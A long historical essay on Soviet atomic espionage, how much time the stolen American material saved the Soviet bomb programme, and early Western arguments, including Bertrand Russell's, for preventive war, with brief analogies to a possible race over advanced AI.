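# Atomic Espionage and the Early Debate over Preventive War, and What They Imply for AI

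## The American atomic monopoly and the meaning of preventive war

The United States set off the first atomic explosion on 16 July 1945, and for the next four years no other country had an atomic bomb. This atomic monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Most American officials had expected that test later. Several people inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, had passed its secrets to Moscow.

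During the atomic monopoly, and for about a year after it ended, some American officers, scientists and public officials argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it grew too strong to attack safely. No president took the advice. Between 1960 and 1964, American officials also studied attacks on the nuclear programme of the People's Republic of China, but again no attack followed. In both episodes, a leading power had the means to interfere as a rival approached a weapon that would change the balance between them.

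### What a bomb programme needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Above a critical mass, which depends on the material and its density, each split causes more than one other and the chain reaction grows exponentially. A country that wants a bomb therefore needs fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and a working design that brings the material together so quickly that much of it reacts before the heat blows it apart.

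The fissile material is the most expensive part of building an atomic bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is so chemically similar that ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. The Nuclear Museum lists four physical methods of separation that the Manhattan Project investigated at the same time: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and liquid thermal diffusion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that separating uranium took about 60% of the project's budget.

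Plutonium is a cheaper route. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the remaining uranium, though this is dangerous because the used fuel is intensely radioactive. The reactor needs natural uranium and a moderator, such as very pure graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons down. By Ord's figures, a graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes of uranium, while a heavy-water reactor needs one or two. The American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, took about a fifth of the budget.

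Uranium-235 and plutonium call for different bomb designs. In a gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another to form a critical mass. This was simple enough that the United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without testing one first. Plutonium does not work in a gun because plutonium from a reactor always contains some plutonium-240, which sets off the chain reaction while the two pieces are still coming together, and the bomb fizzles. The US Department of Energy's *Early Bomb Design* explains that a gun would have worked only with absolutely pure plutonium, which the project had no way to make.

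The designers turned instead to implosion, in which conventional explosives around a ball of plutonium send shock waves inward that squeeze it until it becomes critical. The Department of Energy's *Implosion Design* describes the idea as simple in principle but dependent on very precise explosives. Ord doubts that the Americans would have managed it in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Yet Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

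Ord distinguishes the parts of such a project that depend on "insight", where a few gifted people can make sudden progress, from those that depend on "grind", where money and labour produce steady progress. Implosion was mostly insight and uranium separation was mostly grind. The American programme needed a great deal of both. It spent $1.83 billion, about three-quarters of one per cent of a year's GDP, and employed just over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

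A spy can smuggle out a description of an implosion bomb or advice on how to lay out a reactor, but not the reactor itself or several tonnes of uranium ore. How much time a stolen design saves therefore depends on whether the country receiving it was waiting for the design or for the material.

### Preventive war, preemptive attack and the window

A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A preemptive attack is a first strike against a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. The History News Network gives the usual examples of both. Textbooks of international law tend to present Israel's 1967 strike on Arab forces as justified preemption. Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor was preventive, because Japan aimed to cripple American power in the Pacific while the odds were still in its favour.

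Preemption and prevention differ in motive as well as timing. The political scientist Jack Levy writes in *Preventive War* that a state that preempts does not want a war and thinks it has no choice, while a state that acts preventively wants the war now because it expects to fight later on worse terms. He sums up the preventive logic as "better now than later". He adds that weak states seldom reason this way about strong ones, though he treats Japan in 1941 as an important exception. The United States after 1945 was a more typical case, a strong state watching a weaker rival catch up.

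Not everyone accepts that the line between preemption and prevention is clear. The strategist Colin Gray complained that officials in the 2000s confused preemption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is not. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report to the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, answered that the academics who made this complaint had trouble drawing the line themselves, and that much of the distinction expressed a moral preference. The report has a point, since imminence is a matter of degree and a government with preventive motives has good reason to claim that it acted just in time. The distinction still holds well enough for the atomic cases, because the argument for striking the Soviet Union in 1946, or China in 1963, was based on what the rival would be able to do some years later.

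The word "war" also calls for caution. Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive, because he cannot think of a single war for which that motive was sufficient. He keeps the phrase "preventive war" for convenience, using it for either a strategy or a war whose main cause was the preventive motive. Preventive action can also stop short of war, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Levy argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke some use of force when they take the rival across an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. American advocates of attacking the Soviet Union mostly had a full-scale war in mind, while the plans for attacking China concentrated on its nuclear sites.

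The window is the period in which a leading state can still attack before its rival gains the weapon. Against the Soviet Union, it opened with the first American bomb at the earliest, and the obvious date for its closing is the Soviet test of 1949, though neither end is that sharp. The leading state has to guess the closing date from intelligence about a secret programme. One successful test does not give a rival an arsenal or the aircraft to deliver it, which is why some Americans still thought in 1950 that the window was open. An attack may reopen the window only briefly. Levy notes that the gain may not be worth the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years.

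### Chronology, 1941–1964

The Soviet and American bomb programmes started within a year of each other but moved at very different speeds. *David Holloway's Interview*, published by the Nuclear Museum, dates the Soviet project from a directive that Stalin signed in September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad. That same month, the American project got its permanent head, General Leslie Groves, and top priority for supplies. By Ord's count, the Soviet effort in 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Stalin made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima, with orders to spare no expense even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, told the museum that official Soviet figures showed more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way by 1951, many of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

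| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | Vannevar Bush, who runs American wartime research, briefs President Franklin Roosevelt on a British report that a uranium bomb is feasible. Roosevelt tells him to go ahead. A Soviet agent sends the same report to Moscow, where nobody acts on it. |
| September 1942 | Groves takes over the Manhattan Project. On 28 September Stalin orders a study of whether a uranium bomb is possible. |
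| 16 July 1945 | Trinity: the United States explodes a plutonium implosion device in New Mexico. The atomic monopoly begins. |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium gun-type bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki. |
| August 1945 | Stalin makes the Soviet bomb a crash programme. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb, a plutonium implosion device, in Kazakhstan. The atomic monopoly ends. |
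| 23 September 1949 | President Harry Truman announces that the Soviet Union has set off an atomic explosion. |
| 2 February 1950 | British police arrest Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. |
| April 1950 | Truman receives NSC-68, a paper by State and Defense Department officials that calls for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. |
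| 25 June 1950 | North Korea invades South Korea and the Korean War begins. |
| 1960–1964 | American officials study ways to stop or delay China's nuclear programme, including by force. |
| 16 October 1964 | China tests its first atomic bomb. |

Moscow did not announce its 1949 atomic test. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, American and British weather aircraft discovered it by collecting radioactive samples on special paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior people in Washington doubted that the American monopoly was over, or did not want to believe it.

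As the table shows, the American public learned of the Soviet bomb more than four months before it learned about Fuchs, so most of those who argued about attacking the Soviet Union during the monopoly did not know how much Moscow had stolen. News of the Soviet test in September 1949, Fuchs's arrest, NSC-68 and the outbreak of war in Korea all came within ten months. Anyone who claims that the discovery of the theft changed American thinking about war therefore has to separate its effect from the effects of the other three events.

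### The question and the evidence

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a rival needs seven years to build a bomb unaided and that theft saves it two. The window then closes after five years. Whether this makes war less likely depends on what the leading state would have done in the two years it lost, and on how it reacts to a rival that is catching up faster. Three answers are possible for the Soviet case:

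- The theft made preventive war less likely, because it closed the window before the United States had talked itself into attacking.
- The theft made preventive war more likely, because it hastened the shift in power that Americans feared and so strengthened the case for fighting at once.
- The theft made no difference, because the United States would have refused to attack whether the Soviet bomb came in 1949 or several years later.

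People who study AI cite this history because they can imagine a similar sequence, in which one state pulls ahead in a technology that its rivals fear, the rivals steal what they can, and one side considers force before the gap closes or becomes permanent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare the need for an AI strategy with the early years of nuclear strategy. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a race for AGI (AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks) could end in a preventive war. They think such a war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

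No single kind of evidence on the atomic side covers the whole question. Historians can reconstruct the Soviet programme step by step, ask which steps held up the others, and estimate how much time the stolen intelligence saved. They can do this better now than during the Cold War. Holloway wrote his history when almost nothing had come out in the Soviet Union, but readers can now see the reports that Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, wrote on the intelligence. A reconstruction cannot settle how Washington would have used the time, however. The best sources for that are American policy papers, though the reasons officials put in writing may not be the ones that moved the president. Historians can use the deliberations over China to check whether the same reasons carried weight against a weaker rival and under other presidents.

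Political scientists have also built formal models of when a declining state gains by fighting early. These make the logic exact, though Levy objects that they treat power as a single quantity, when in practice states fear particular things such as a railway, an arms delivery or a bomb. Comparative studies compare the atomic cases with other attacks on nuclear programmes, and counterfactual histories consider what might have happened if the Soviet test had come in, say, 1952. Studies of AI have no preventive war over AI to examine, so they rely on scenarios and on analogies with cases like these. Ord warns that the analogy is loose because the bomb, unlike new general technologies, was a weapon, its makers raced each other in a world war, and companies may now do much of the work that national programmes did then. He suggests reading the history as an account of "another traveller's journey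 in a nearby land".

The shortage of cases is the more basic difficulty. Ord can treat the building of the bomb as something like a natural experiment, since all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it and their programmes went differently. But there is only one case of a state with a nuclear monopoly deciding whether to attack a rival that was about to break it. The United States also refrained from attacking China in 1964, but by then it had long since lost its monopoly, and the theft of its secrets was no longer the issue. Levy cites both cases as proof that states do not always answer a rival's rise with war, and two cases cannot establish more than that. He adds that most case studies of preventive war focus on the potential attacker and neglect its rival, including whether the rival feared an attack and tried to buy time.

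## What Soviet spies delivered and how much time it saved

The theft's effect on American choices depends on how much sooner it let the Soviets test a bomb, which depends on who the spies were and what they could see. A safety technician at a uranium plant could not describe a bomb as a Los Alamos theorist could, but he might know things about the plant that no theorist did.

The spies worked for two rival Soviet agencies, the foreign arm of the secret police and the GRU, the army's intelligence service. The first changed its name several times, but historians often call it the KGB throughout. The two agencies told each other little. The historian John Earl Haynes says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* that the KGB spent years trying to recruit Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, without knowing that he already worked for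 the GRU.

### The spies and their material

The first important source was John Cairncross, secretary to Lord Hankey, the cabinet member whose committee supervised the British atomic programme. Cairncross passed on the reports that reached Hankey's office. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), a history that draws on Russian publications of the 1990s, credits the diplomat Donald Maclean instead. Haynes and Holloway both name Cairncross, and his job makes him the much more likely source.

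In the autumn of 1941, Moscow learned from London mainly that the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists, had concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kg) of highly enriched uranium (roughly 90% uranium-235) would make a bomb. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had already calculated a figure of about 10 kg, in a paper that the German invasion kept out of print. Holloway said in an interview with the Nuclear Museum that they had started from a published article by Rudolf Peierls, whose secret memorandum had led the British to set up the MAUD committee. So the physics in the stolen report was less of a revelation to Moscow than the British government's belief in it.

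Klaus Fuchs was the most senior of the spies and helped the Soviet bomb designers most. A communist who had fled Germany for Britain, he joined British bomb research in 1941 and offered his help to Moscow. The British sent him to the United States at the end of 1943. He worked first in New York on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. In February 1944 he began meeting Harry Gold, an American chemist who acted as his courier. The KGB lost contact with Fuchs for some months when he moved to Los Alamos later that year. By the time Gold found him again, Fuchs was working on the plutonium bomb in the theoretical division.

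Fuchs gave the Soviets two pieces of information that bore directly on their timetable. The first was a warning that a defect in reactor-made plutonium rules out a gun design. Holloway calls this information totally new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium samples to analyse. The second was a detailed description of the bomb, which Fuchs handed over in June 1945, a month before Trinity. It included a sketch, a list of components and their important dimensions.

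Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to head the theoretical department of the British atomic centre at Harwell, and kept spying until 1949. According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's history, Moscow also knew from him how small the American arsenal was: nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948.

Theodore Hall, a far more junior physicist than Fuchs, worked on the plutonium side of Los Alamos. He had graduated from Harvard at eighteen and was nineteen when he went looking for a Soviet intelligence officer while on leave in New York in October 1944. He gave the KGB the implosion design separately from Fuchs. A May 1945 cable from New York to Moscow shows that he also reported on methods of separating uranium.

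David Greenglass, the third source at Los Alamos, was an army machinist who made models of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the shock wave on the plutonium. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of industrial spies, recruited him late in 1944 through Greenglass's wife. Greenglass understood much less physics than the other two, but he gave the Soviets a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism as well as information.

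Haynes considered these three, a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a craftsman, a perfect combination. Each described the same bomb from a different position. An intelligence service with only one source can never be sure that he isn't exaggerating or working for the other side.

The remaining spies knew more about making fissile material than about bombs:

- Clarence Hiskey worked on gaseous diffusion at Columbia University and then moved to the project's laboratory in Chicago. He was reporting to the GRU by 1943, until the US Army, on a tip from the FBI, posted him to rural Canada.
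- Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and another of Rosenberg's recruits, belonged to the team that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. He passed on plant designs from early 1944, but he refused to move to Oak Ridge because he had money in a holiday resort in upstate New York.
- George Koval was born in America, trained as an engineer in Moscow and was working for the GRU when the US Army drafted him. By luck the army made him a radiation safety technician at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio, where he stayed until 1946.
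- Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, reported on the reactor project at Chalk River in Canada and handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235.
- Oscar Seborer was a further spy at Los Alamos, whom historians identified only in 2019. What he passed on is still unclear. Moscow eventually withdrew both him and Koval from the United States, but trusted them too little to make much use of them.

Nunn May's sample suggests how little a spy could do to supply material for a bomb. Shamberg puts the weapons-grade uranium in one bomb at about 15 kg, some ninety million times what Nunn May delivered.

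Historians who worked from KGB files estimate that Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material in total. The list of known spies is certainly incomplete. Haynes points out that far more of the KGB's records have leaked than the GRU's, and that the Soviet cables American codebreakers later read contain cover names nobody has matched to a person.

### How the Soviet programme used it

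For almost four years the stolen material saved very little time, because the Soviet leadership did little with it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the enemy had planted the reports to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. When Kurchatov first saw them in the autumn of 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Yet by the end of April 1944 his laboratory had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In May 1945 he and Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more people. The crash programme began only on 20 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown publicly that the bomb worked.

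What Kurchatov did gain in those years was a sense of which problems mattered. In a memorandum of July 1943 he reviewed 237 reports on the American work. Shamberg itemises 187 of them:

| Subject of the reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Chemistry of uranium, including how to make pure metal | 55 |
| Reactors using uranium and heavy water | 32 |
| Reactors using uranium and graphite | 29 |
| Separating uranium by gaseous diffusion | 29 |
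| Separating uranium by centrifuge | 18 |
| Plutonium and neptunium | 14 |
| A bomb made from uranium-235 | 10 |

At this stage nearly all the intelligence concerned fissile material, with little on the bomb itself. Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB in the United States, so much of this intelligence probably came through the GRU or through Britain, which was exchanging results with the Americans.

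Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he steered them by suggesting promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and they did the work themselves. Many of them assumed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov became known for remarkable scientific intuition, which Holloway says often rested on the spies' material. Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory at Sarov from 1946, and a handful of others saw part of this material. Most of the people who built the first Soviet bomb learned only in the 1990s that they had followed an American design.

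The secrecy reduced the time saved, because physicists who were steered towards the right measurement of plutonium, but not given the result, still had to make the measurement. Khariton's group had to check everything in any case, since they could not be sure that Fuchs or his description was reliable. Khariton and his colleague Yurii Smirnov later wrote that establishing the description's authenticity took a large amount of experiment and calculation. This was still much less work than starting from nothing. Kurchatov told Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who supervised him, that espionage had let the programme "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

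By the time Khariton's laboratory opened, the programme could either copy the American design for its first bomb or develop its own. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Fear also influenced the choice, because Stalin and Beria did not believe that their scientists could produce a workable design of their own, and the scientists expected to be punished if the first test failed. A story later circulated that Beria had drawn up a list of who would get a medal and who would be shot. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

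Beria's distrust lasted until shortly after the explosion. At the test site in August 1949, he asked Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American test at Bikini three years earlier, whether the Soviet explosion had looked the same.

The copy was not exact, since reproducing every part precisely would have cost more than adapting the design to Soviet manufacture. The stolen description was also incomplete. Shamberg writes that the designers had intelligence on the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov's team designed the explosive lenses. If that is right, either Greenglass's contribution did not reach the people who needed it, or it was too crude to help them.

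The Soviet programme also had a public guide. On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had made its fissile material. General Groves reasoned that one authorised account would mark the limit of what former employees and journalists could say. He thought the dangerous secrets were in the most technical details, which the report omitted. His critics thought a general outline of the American programme would save a competitor time. The Soviet programme had a translation by the end of 1945.

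The critics had the stronger case, although the outline helped the Soviets less than they feared. According to Shamberg, the Smyth Report led the Soviet programme to adopt gaseous diffusion as its basic method of enriching uranium. Kurchatov had concluded from stolen reports by July 1943 that the Americans were relying mainly on that method. The Smyth Report confirmed this and could circulate openly among the thousands of engineers who were not allowed to see the stolen documents. Neither the report nor the stolen documents explained how to make a good diffusion barrier, so in December 1945 the Soviet authorities had to hold a closed competition among nine institutions to develop one with about a million pores per square centimetre.

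### Which steps the theft could shorten

Stolen information brought the Soviet test forward only where it shortened the critical path, the chain of steps on which any delay holds up the whole project. Other steps can run late without harm because slower steps are still unfinished.

| Step | Soviet dates | What information could do |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Mining ordered November 1942; German stock found May 1945; output grows from 1946 | Almost nothing |
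| First reactor | Running on 25 December 1946 | Show that graphite works and how to purify uranium metal; supply none of either |
| Production reactor | Running in June 1948; closed for repairs January to March 1949 | Guide the choice of type; not prevent breakdowns |
| Plutonium | First solution from the chemical plant in February 1949; finished metal hemispheres in early August | Describe the element's behaviour; not build the plant |
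| Bomb design | Mass of the charge fixed July 1948; design problems solved by January 1949 | Supply a design that had already worked |
| Test | 29 August 1949 | Make failure less likely |

The Soviet bomb project first needed uranium, and in August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where it would come from. The mines of Soviet Central Asia had started in 1943 with a target of four tonnes of uranium salts a year. At that rate, producing the 50 tonnes needed for a graphite reactor would have taken more than twelve years. In April 1945 the mines employed 565 workers, who sent the ore down mountain paths on donkeys.

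Kurchatov got the uranium for his first reactor from Germany. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. American troops had already removed 1,000 tonnes from territory that was about to pass to the Soviet zone. Khariton later quoted Kurchatov as saying that the Neustadt find saved a year on the first reactor. Some Russian accounts say the stolen American bomb design also saved a year. Most of the ore for later reactors came from new mines, most of them in Eastern Europe. Shamberg's figures for 1948 are about 447 tonnes of uranium from Eastern Europe and 136 tonnes from Soviet Central Asia.

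Information helped more with the first reactor. Soviet specialists later boasted that they had taken six months to work out how to produce uranium metal, when the Americans had needed twenty-three. The 55 stolen reports on uranium chemistry account for some of this speed, as does the work of Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist who went to the Soviet Union after the war and became a Hero of Socialist Labour for it. But no report could shorten the time it took to make 45 tonnes of uranium blocks and about 400 tonnes of very pure graphite, and the Moscow factory that made the graphite first had to replace all its equipment. Kurchatov's reactor started almost exactly four years after the first American one.

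The production reactor, in the southern Urals, took another year and a half. Kurchatov had its designers start work in March 1946, before the first reactor was running, and about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on the site in 1947 and 1948. The reactor reached full power in June 1948 and then broke down repeatedly. Holloway remembered that it was closed for a year. Shamberg dated the closure from January to the end of March 1949, which fits better, because a year's closure would have left only about two months of operation between the start-up and the test.

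The chemical processing that followed was on the same scale. Only about 0.01% of the uranium from the reactor ended up as separated plutonium, so the roughly 5 kg in one charge required 50 tonnes of irradiated uranium. By Shamberg's figures for the process, dissolving and treating that much uranium took about 580 tonnes of nitric acid and 100,000 tonnes of cooling water. The first piece of plutonium metal, in April 1949, weighed 8.7 grams. The hemispheres for the bomb were finished at the beginning of August, less than a month before the test.

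The stolen material was most useful for bomb design. Without Fuchs's warning that a gun-type bomb would fail with plutonium, Soviet physicists probably would not have learned this until they could measure their own reactor-made plutonium, in 1947 at the earliest. Instead, Khariton's laboratory could work on implosion from the day it opened, using a description of the bomb that had exploded over Nagasaki.

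However, the designers had solved their problems by January 1949, seven months before the plutonium hemispheres arrived, so espionage may have brought the test forward by less time than it saved on the design. If working out implosion unaided would have taken a year longer, the design would have been ready in January 1950, five months after the plutonium, and the test would have slipped by five months. But if the laboratory needed all seven months for the trials it ran between January and August 1949, the test would have slipped by the whole year. Some of the trials were surely indispensable, so the delay would have been somewhere between five months and a year. By the same arithmetic, a saving of two years on the design would have brought the test forward by between seventeen months and two years.

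In the same programme, good information about the uranium plant was evidently not enough to get it running. Soviet engineers had the Smyth Report, McNutt's plant designs and dozens of stolen reports on diffusion, and the gun design posed little difficulty. The government ordered a uranium bomb for December 1949. But after the diffusion plant started up in 1948, its machinery kept failing, and German specialists whom Kikoin brought in to advise said they had never seen anything on such a scale and could not help. Beria gave the staff three months and told them to pack for prison. Even after repairs, the plant could enrich uranium to only 75%, and a separate electromagnetic plant had to do the rest. The programme had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway believes the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium weapon if the material had come earlier.

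Espionage did not keep the plutonium bomb on schedule either. Kurchatov, who had the American design, at first promised a bomb in 1947. A decree of February 1948 moved the date to March 1949, and the programme missed that date too. The bomb was about two years late by Kurchatov's first estimate, although it came startlingly early to officials in Washington.

### Estimates of the time saved

Nobody can measure the time saved, because that would require knowing when the Soviets would have built a bomb without espionage. Estimates differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about what would have happened instead.

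| Whose judgement | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway's history, as Carnegie Quarterly summarises it | A bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, so between about 16 and 40 months | Soviet archives, interviews with participants, the state of Soviet physics in 1941 |
| Russian publications of the 1990s, as Shamberg reports them | One year | Recollections of the programme; covers the bomb design only |
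| Khariton and Smirnov | No figure; intelligence played an "outstanding role" but the scientists' own work was decisive | Experience of running the weapons laboratory |
| Haynes, in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History | No figure; "much faster and much cheaper" | The American mistakes that Soviet engineers could avoid |

The first two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Holloway's covers all the intelligence from the MAUD report onwards, while the Russian one covers only the copying of the American design. If the design alone saved a year of work, guidance about reactors, uranium metal and the behaviour of plutonium could plausibly have saved another. But the savings can't safely be added up, because some would have overlapped or made no difference while the project was waiting on other work.

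The Soviet scientists were defending their share of the credit for the bomb, and so were the former intelligence officers they were answering. Those officers, among them Pavel Sudoplatov, claimed in the 1990s that spies deserved the main credit. Two admissions are stronger evidence than the rest because they went against the interests of the people who made them. Khariton, the chief designer, said in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one. The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, which had reason to exaggerate its predecessors' role, stated in May 1994 that they had played a subsidiary part.

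Haynes argues persuasively that espionage helped the Soviet programme by showing it which of the several American methods for separating uranium and making plutonium worked. But he also says that the Soviet bomb took only a fraction of the time, money and manpower that the American one did, and the record does not support that. The New York Review of Books puts the interval from the start of the Soviet crash programme to its test at four years, about the same as for the Americans. A 1950 estimate by the Central Intelligence Agency put the Soviet bomb's workforce at up to 460,000, several times the Manhattan Project's peak, though that count includes a mining effort that the Americans could largely do without. Haynes's claim is stronger if the comparison is with the same poor and devastated country exploring every American dead end for itself.

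In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which weighed nearly half as much as the copy and had about twice the power. This suggests that the stolen design saved at most about two years, since Soviet physicists could evidently invent a better bomb by then. The saving may have been smaller, because Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the decision to copy had slowed work on the Soviet design. Experiments on it still began in the spring of 1948, and by 1949 four of the physicists had reported that calculation and experiment proved it superior. If the laboratory had put all its effort into that design, it might have had a bomb in 1950.

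The 1951 design was independent in the sense that nobody had stolen it, but its date does not show when Soviet physicists would have reached it without seeing American drawings. Its designers had spent years studying the American bomb and had watched a version of it explode. They already had the explosives, instruments and test range that the copy had required. Fuchs had also given them their reason to work on implosion.

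Espionage explains only part of the American surprise at the Soviet test in 1949, though some accounts treat that surprise as a measure of what the spies achieved. In his foreword to Shamberg's study, the US Air Force economist Raymond Franck says the test came "at least five years too early for Western comfort". Even on Holloway's longest estimate, the theft explains about three of those years, and the rest was forecasting error. Shamberg blames the error on American ignorance of how good Soviet physicists were, how strong the arms industry had become and how much Stalin would take from the rest of the economy to get a bomb. A correct forecast for a Soviet programme without spies might therefore have been 1951 or 1952, while many Americans expected a bomb in the mid-1950s.

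The estimates mostly leave out the value of having a more reliable design. If the designers had tested an untried bomb in August 1949 and it had fizzled, Beria might have had them arrested, and a second attempt would have had to wait until the fault was found and the one working reactor had bred more plutonium. The stolen design protected the programme against such a delay. We can't know whether the delay would otherwise have occurred, but the Soviet leaders cared enough about the risk to accept a heavier and weaker bomb for their first test.

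## The arguments for attacking the Soviet Union, 1945–1950

Anyone who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb had to guess how much time was left. In the spring of 1945, General Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build one, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an Energy Department history. He expected the American lead to bring long-term military and diplomatic advantage. But in January 1947, Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army Staff's director of plans and operations, told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

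The people who wanted to use the time did not all want the same thing, though later writers often lump them together. They made three different proposals:

- **An ultimatum.** The United States and its allies would demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and would threaten war if it refused.
- **A strike on the bomb programme.** American bombers would destroy the Soviet reactors, plants and laboratories.
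- **General war.** The United States would set out to defeat the Soviet Union as a whole.

An ultimatum might succeed without fighting, but whoever issues one has to decide what to do if the other side refuses. A strike on a few plants might lead to general war even if the attacker did not want one.

### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell left the fullest record of any advocate. He had gone to prison for his pacifist writing in the First World War, and his readers were startled to find him talking of war with Russia. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) examined more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 to see whether he called for war only if the Soviets refused to give way, and whether he expected them to refuse. Someone who threatens war expecting the other side to give way does not expect to cause a war, but if he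 expects a refusal, he is close to advocating the war itself.

Perkins finds that Russell never called for an unconditional attack. In a letter of 1 September 1945, Russell wrote that the world could be saved only if America went to war with Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to establish a world empire, but that he "should not dream of advocating" this. The following month, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation of states that would invite the Soviet Union to join. He thought war would be justified if a state refused to join and could not be persuaded peacefully, if the confederation could win without exhausting itself, if the new world government was democratic, and if the purpose was to make later wars less likely.

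Russell repeated the proposal in harder language over the next two years. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance should offer Russia membership and say that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way. In another speech that year he said that if the West forced the issue in the next year or two, only one side would have atomic bombs. This was a much better forecast than Groves's. The Soviet test, which espionage had brought forward, came about twenty-one months after the Royal Empire Society speech.

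Russell lost his optimism in 1948. The Soviet Union had kept rejecting the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, and in February the Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In March he still favoured the threat but gave "no opinion" on whether it would work. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins calls this letter the only place, public or private, where Russell recommended a threat that he expected to fail.

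That November, at Westminster School in London, someone asked Russell about Britain's chances of surviving another war. He answered that if Soviet policy did not change, the West could fight before the Soviets had the bomb, fight afterwards with frightful losses, or submit. He ruled out submission and said the choice between the other two was clear. Newspapers reported that he had called for atomic war. Russell protested that he had not urged immediate war, and his prepared talk had recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win.

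Scholars still argue over how far Russell is excused by having called for war only if the Soviet Union refused his terms. The philosopher Douglas Lackey wrote that the Soviet Union could not accept a demand to give up its sovereignty, so the condition hardly mattered. Perkins replies that Russell asked it to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep its socialism. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR*, goes further and describes the policy as a threat meant to prevent war. He points out that Russell's pacifism had always allowed for exceptional wars.

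Blitz is probably right about Russell's motive, but Lackey has a strong point about the policy. Moscow had already refused the Baruch Plan, which asked for less than Russell did, although nobody had threatened war over it. Russell himself wrote in 1945 that after a refusal a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find", and he told an interviewer in 1959 that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Russians and, if they declined, forming it without them while still working to bring them in.

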